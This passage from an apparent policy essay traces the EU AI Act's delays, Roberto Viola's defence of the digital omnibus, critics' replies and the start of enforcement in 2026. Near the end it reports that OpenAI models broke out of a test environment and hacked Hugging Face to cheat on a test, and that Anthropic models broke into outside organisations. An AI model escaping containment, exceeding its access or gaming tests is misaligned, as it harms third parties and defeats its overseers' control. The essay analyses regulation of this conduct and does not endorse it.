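| Duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
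| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties on general-purpose models survived, although some companies were still asking lawmakers in 2026 to pause them along with the other rules. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed the same duties that negotiators had agreed in December 2023. In addition to models, the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

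In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted to regulate uses of AI by law and leave models to codes of conduct. The result was almost the reverse. By August 2026 the Commission could fine model developers, while most of the rules on high-risk uses, which nobody had seriously opposed in 2023, would not apply for more than a year. The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because makers of high-risk products were still waiting for their standards, whereas model developers already had a code to follow. The delay had little to do with the old argument about whether risk lies in models or their uses.

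### Viola's defence of the omnibus

On 7 May 2026 The Parliament, a Brussels magazine, published an interview that introduced Viola as leading the effort to simplify the EU's rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. In *How the EU's digital omnibus could boost SME investment* (Puggioni, 2026), he said that companies worried less about the cost of following rules than about different authorities interpreting them differently.

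The chief executives complained of unclear rules in their letter, which partly supports Viola. But companies had also complained about cost, as the trade associations led by DIGITALEUROPE did in 2023. He said the Commission had spent a year talking to European companies, but he gave no figures on what they had told it.

His diagnosis also fits some parts of the omnibus better than others. If the problem is that authorities disagree, giving one office responsibility for more systems should help, and so should finishing the standards. Postponing the rules helps only if somebody uses the extra time to finish the standards. Puggioni suggested to him that such packages were creating more uncertainty than they removed. Viola replied that they were meant to reduce uncertainty and that the Commission would make sure of this in the negotiations. A company preparing for August 2026 had good reason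 to find this statement of intent unsatisfying, since the old deadline was still the law on the day the interview appeared.

Viola's second argument was that in AI, anything that shortened the time to market could be a "make it or break it" opportunity. He expected the changes to benefit small and medium-sized companies in particular, along with firms slightly too large to count as small. One measure he called crucial would let companies that put AI into physical products test those products in real-world conditions and use regulatory sandboxes, in which they try out a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

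He also said that the changes could save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers administrative savings across the wider package, so it is a poor guide to the value of the AI Act amendments. Viola cited it while describing a single system for reporting information to the authorities, which has little to do with when the high-risk rules start.

He added that simplification alone was "not enough" and that Europe needed more investment in innovation and stronger financial support for growing firms. This part of his position has changed the least. In February 2024 he was encouraging companies to use the EU's supercomputers, and in the Euronews interview he wanted top-tier computing and "AI factories" where start-ups, researchers and established industries could work together.

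Viola did not discuss the duties on general-purpose models, even when Puggioni suggested in a question that American and Chinese companies led in such models and that Europe could concentrate on specialised ones. He answered that the race was just starting and that Europe had the people, money and market to be among the winners. If he is right, European developers will eventually build models large enough to fall under the heavier duties, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared in 2023.

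### The critics' reply

Critics doubted that the omnibus was mere simplification. Trialoog's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) described only a small difference between easing burdens and removing safeguards, and presented as telling the Commission's firm emphasis on "Europe's highest standards" of protection in its press release. In its own *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a reply to the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and civil society, the Commission still maintained that the proposals reduced administrative burdens while upholding fundamental rights.

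*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for Parliament, separates administrative simplification from changes to the substance of the law. Letting a company report a cyberattack once instead of several times is an administrative change that reduces nobody's protection. Postponing the high-risk rules is a substantive change, at least for a while, because a job applicant whom a faulty hiring tool rejects in early 2027 will not have the safeguards due under the original timetable, however good the reason for the delay.

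The other complaint, made in Eyes on Europe's *Digital Omnibus*, was that although the package would make procedures easier, cheaper compliance, wider access to data and later oversight would mostly benefit the firms with the largest infrastructure, many of them not European. This is persuasive about data, since a company with enormous computing power can do more with extra training material than a start-up can, but less so about the AI Act. The largest American developers were still subject to the model duties, and the postponed rules also burden European manufacturers and small software firms.

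European industry can be a powerful lobby too. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as an AI envoy. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reported that the appointment came weeks after Siemens had helped to roll back the Act, and that critics thought it gave industry lobbyists influence over policy. Siemens had also signed the 2025 letter. These facts make it harder to present the omnibus mainly as help for start-ups, though they don't show that Viola was acting for Siemens.

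### Continuity or reversal

One of two plausible readings of Viola's record over these years is that his position hardly changed. In September 2024 he opposed additional regulation, and the omnibus was meant to reduce regulation. He had called for straightforward rules and for refining the existing ones, and the general-purpose rules he was responsible for enforcing kept their content and their dates. Even the delay fits the slow-release comparison he and Lucilla Sioli made in 2021, which relied on standards to supply the details, so it made some sense to wait when the standards were late.

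The other reading is that he gave up his earlier position. He had said the priority was to enforce the existing rules, and 14 months later the Commission proposed postponing a large part of them before anyone had enforced them. The high-risk rules were also the centre of the law he had defended in 2021 as one that would age well. EU lawmakers amended the law less than two years after it entered into force.

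The first reading is right about general-purpose AI, and the second is right about high-risk uses. However, it would be unfair to attribute the whole change to Viola, since the decision was the commissioners' to make and Virkkunen had publicly considered a partial delay months earlier. Viola's personal view of postponing the high-risk rules is unknown. His words in 2024 left him some room to change position, because he had put enforcement first only "for the time being".

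### Enforcement begins

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then the AI Office had relied on cooperation, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) describes its first year as one of support and "technical compliance dialogues" with companies.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) instead reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had put the number of staff working on AI safety at 40. The three figures probably describe much the same group. The Office as a whole had outgrown the staffing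 estimate of early 2024, but about 40 people is still a small team to examine the work of the world's leading AI companies.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser. Employees of AI companies can report violations confidentially, and firms that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. The three governments' non-paper had included a similar idea.

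The Office used its powers within weeks. By early September it had asked selected developers of the most advanced models about security and safety, and sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 firms, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

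The first hard case came from two incidents that the companies involved disclosed in July, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing.

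In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen described the Office's requests that month without naming the companies. She said the requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

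It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts both incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real organisations. But that exception seems to be meant for deliberate trials, and neither company intended its models to operate outside the laboratory. The Commission would have a stronger case if a model was already on sale when the company tested it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

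These incidents are better evidence for regulating models than anything available in 2023. The models did damage before anyone had turned them into a product for a customer, whereas the three governments had argued that the risk lay in applications. Awkwardly for the Commission, the law may not apply because the damage came so early. Viola said confidently in Lugano that experts would be able to intercept an AI that got past the rules, but in these cases the AI had already broken into other organisations' systems by the time the companies told the public.

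Viola was still director-general in June 2026, when Sky TG24's *Il futuro tech dell'Europa* featured his views on chips, quantum technology, biotechnology and energy, and the Commission is not known to have named a successor since. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Viola is not known to have commented on the investigation.
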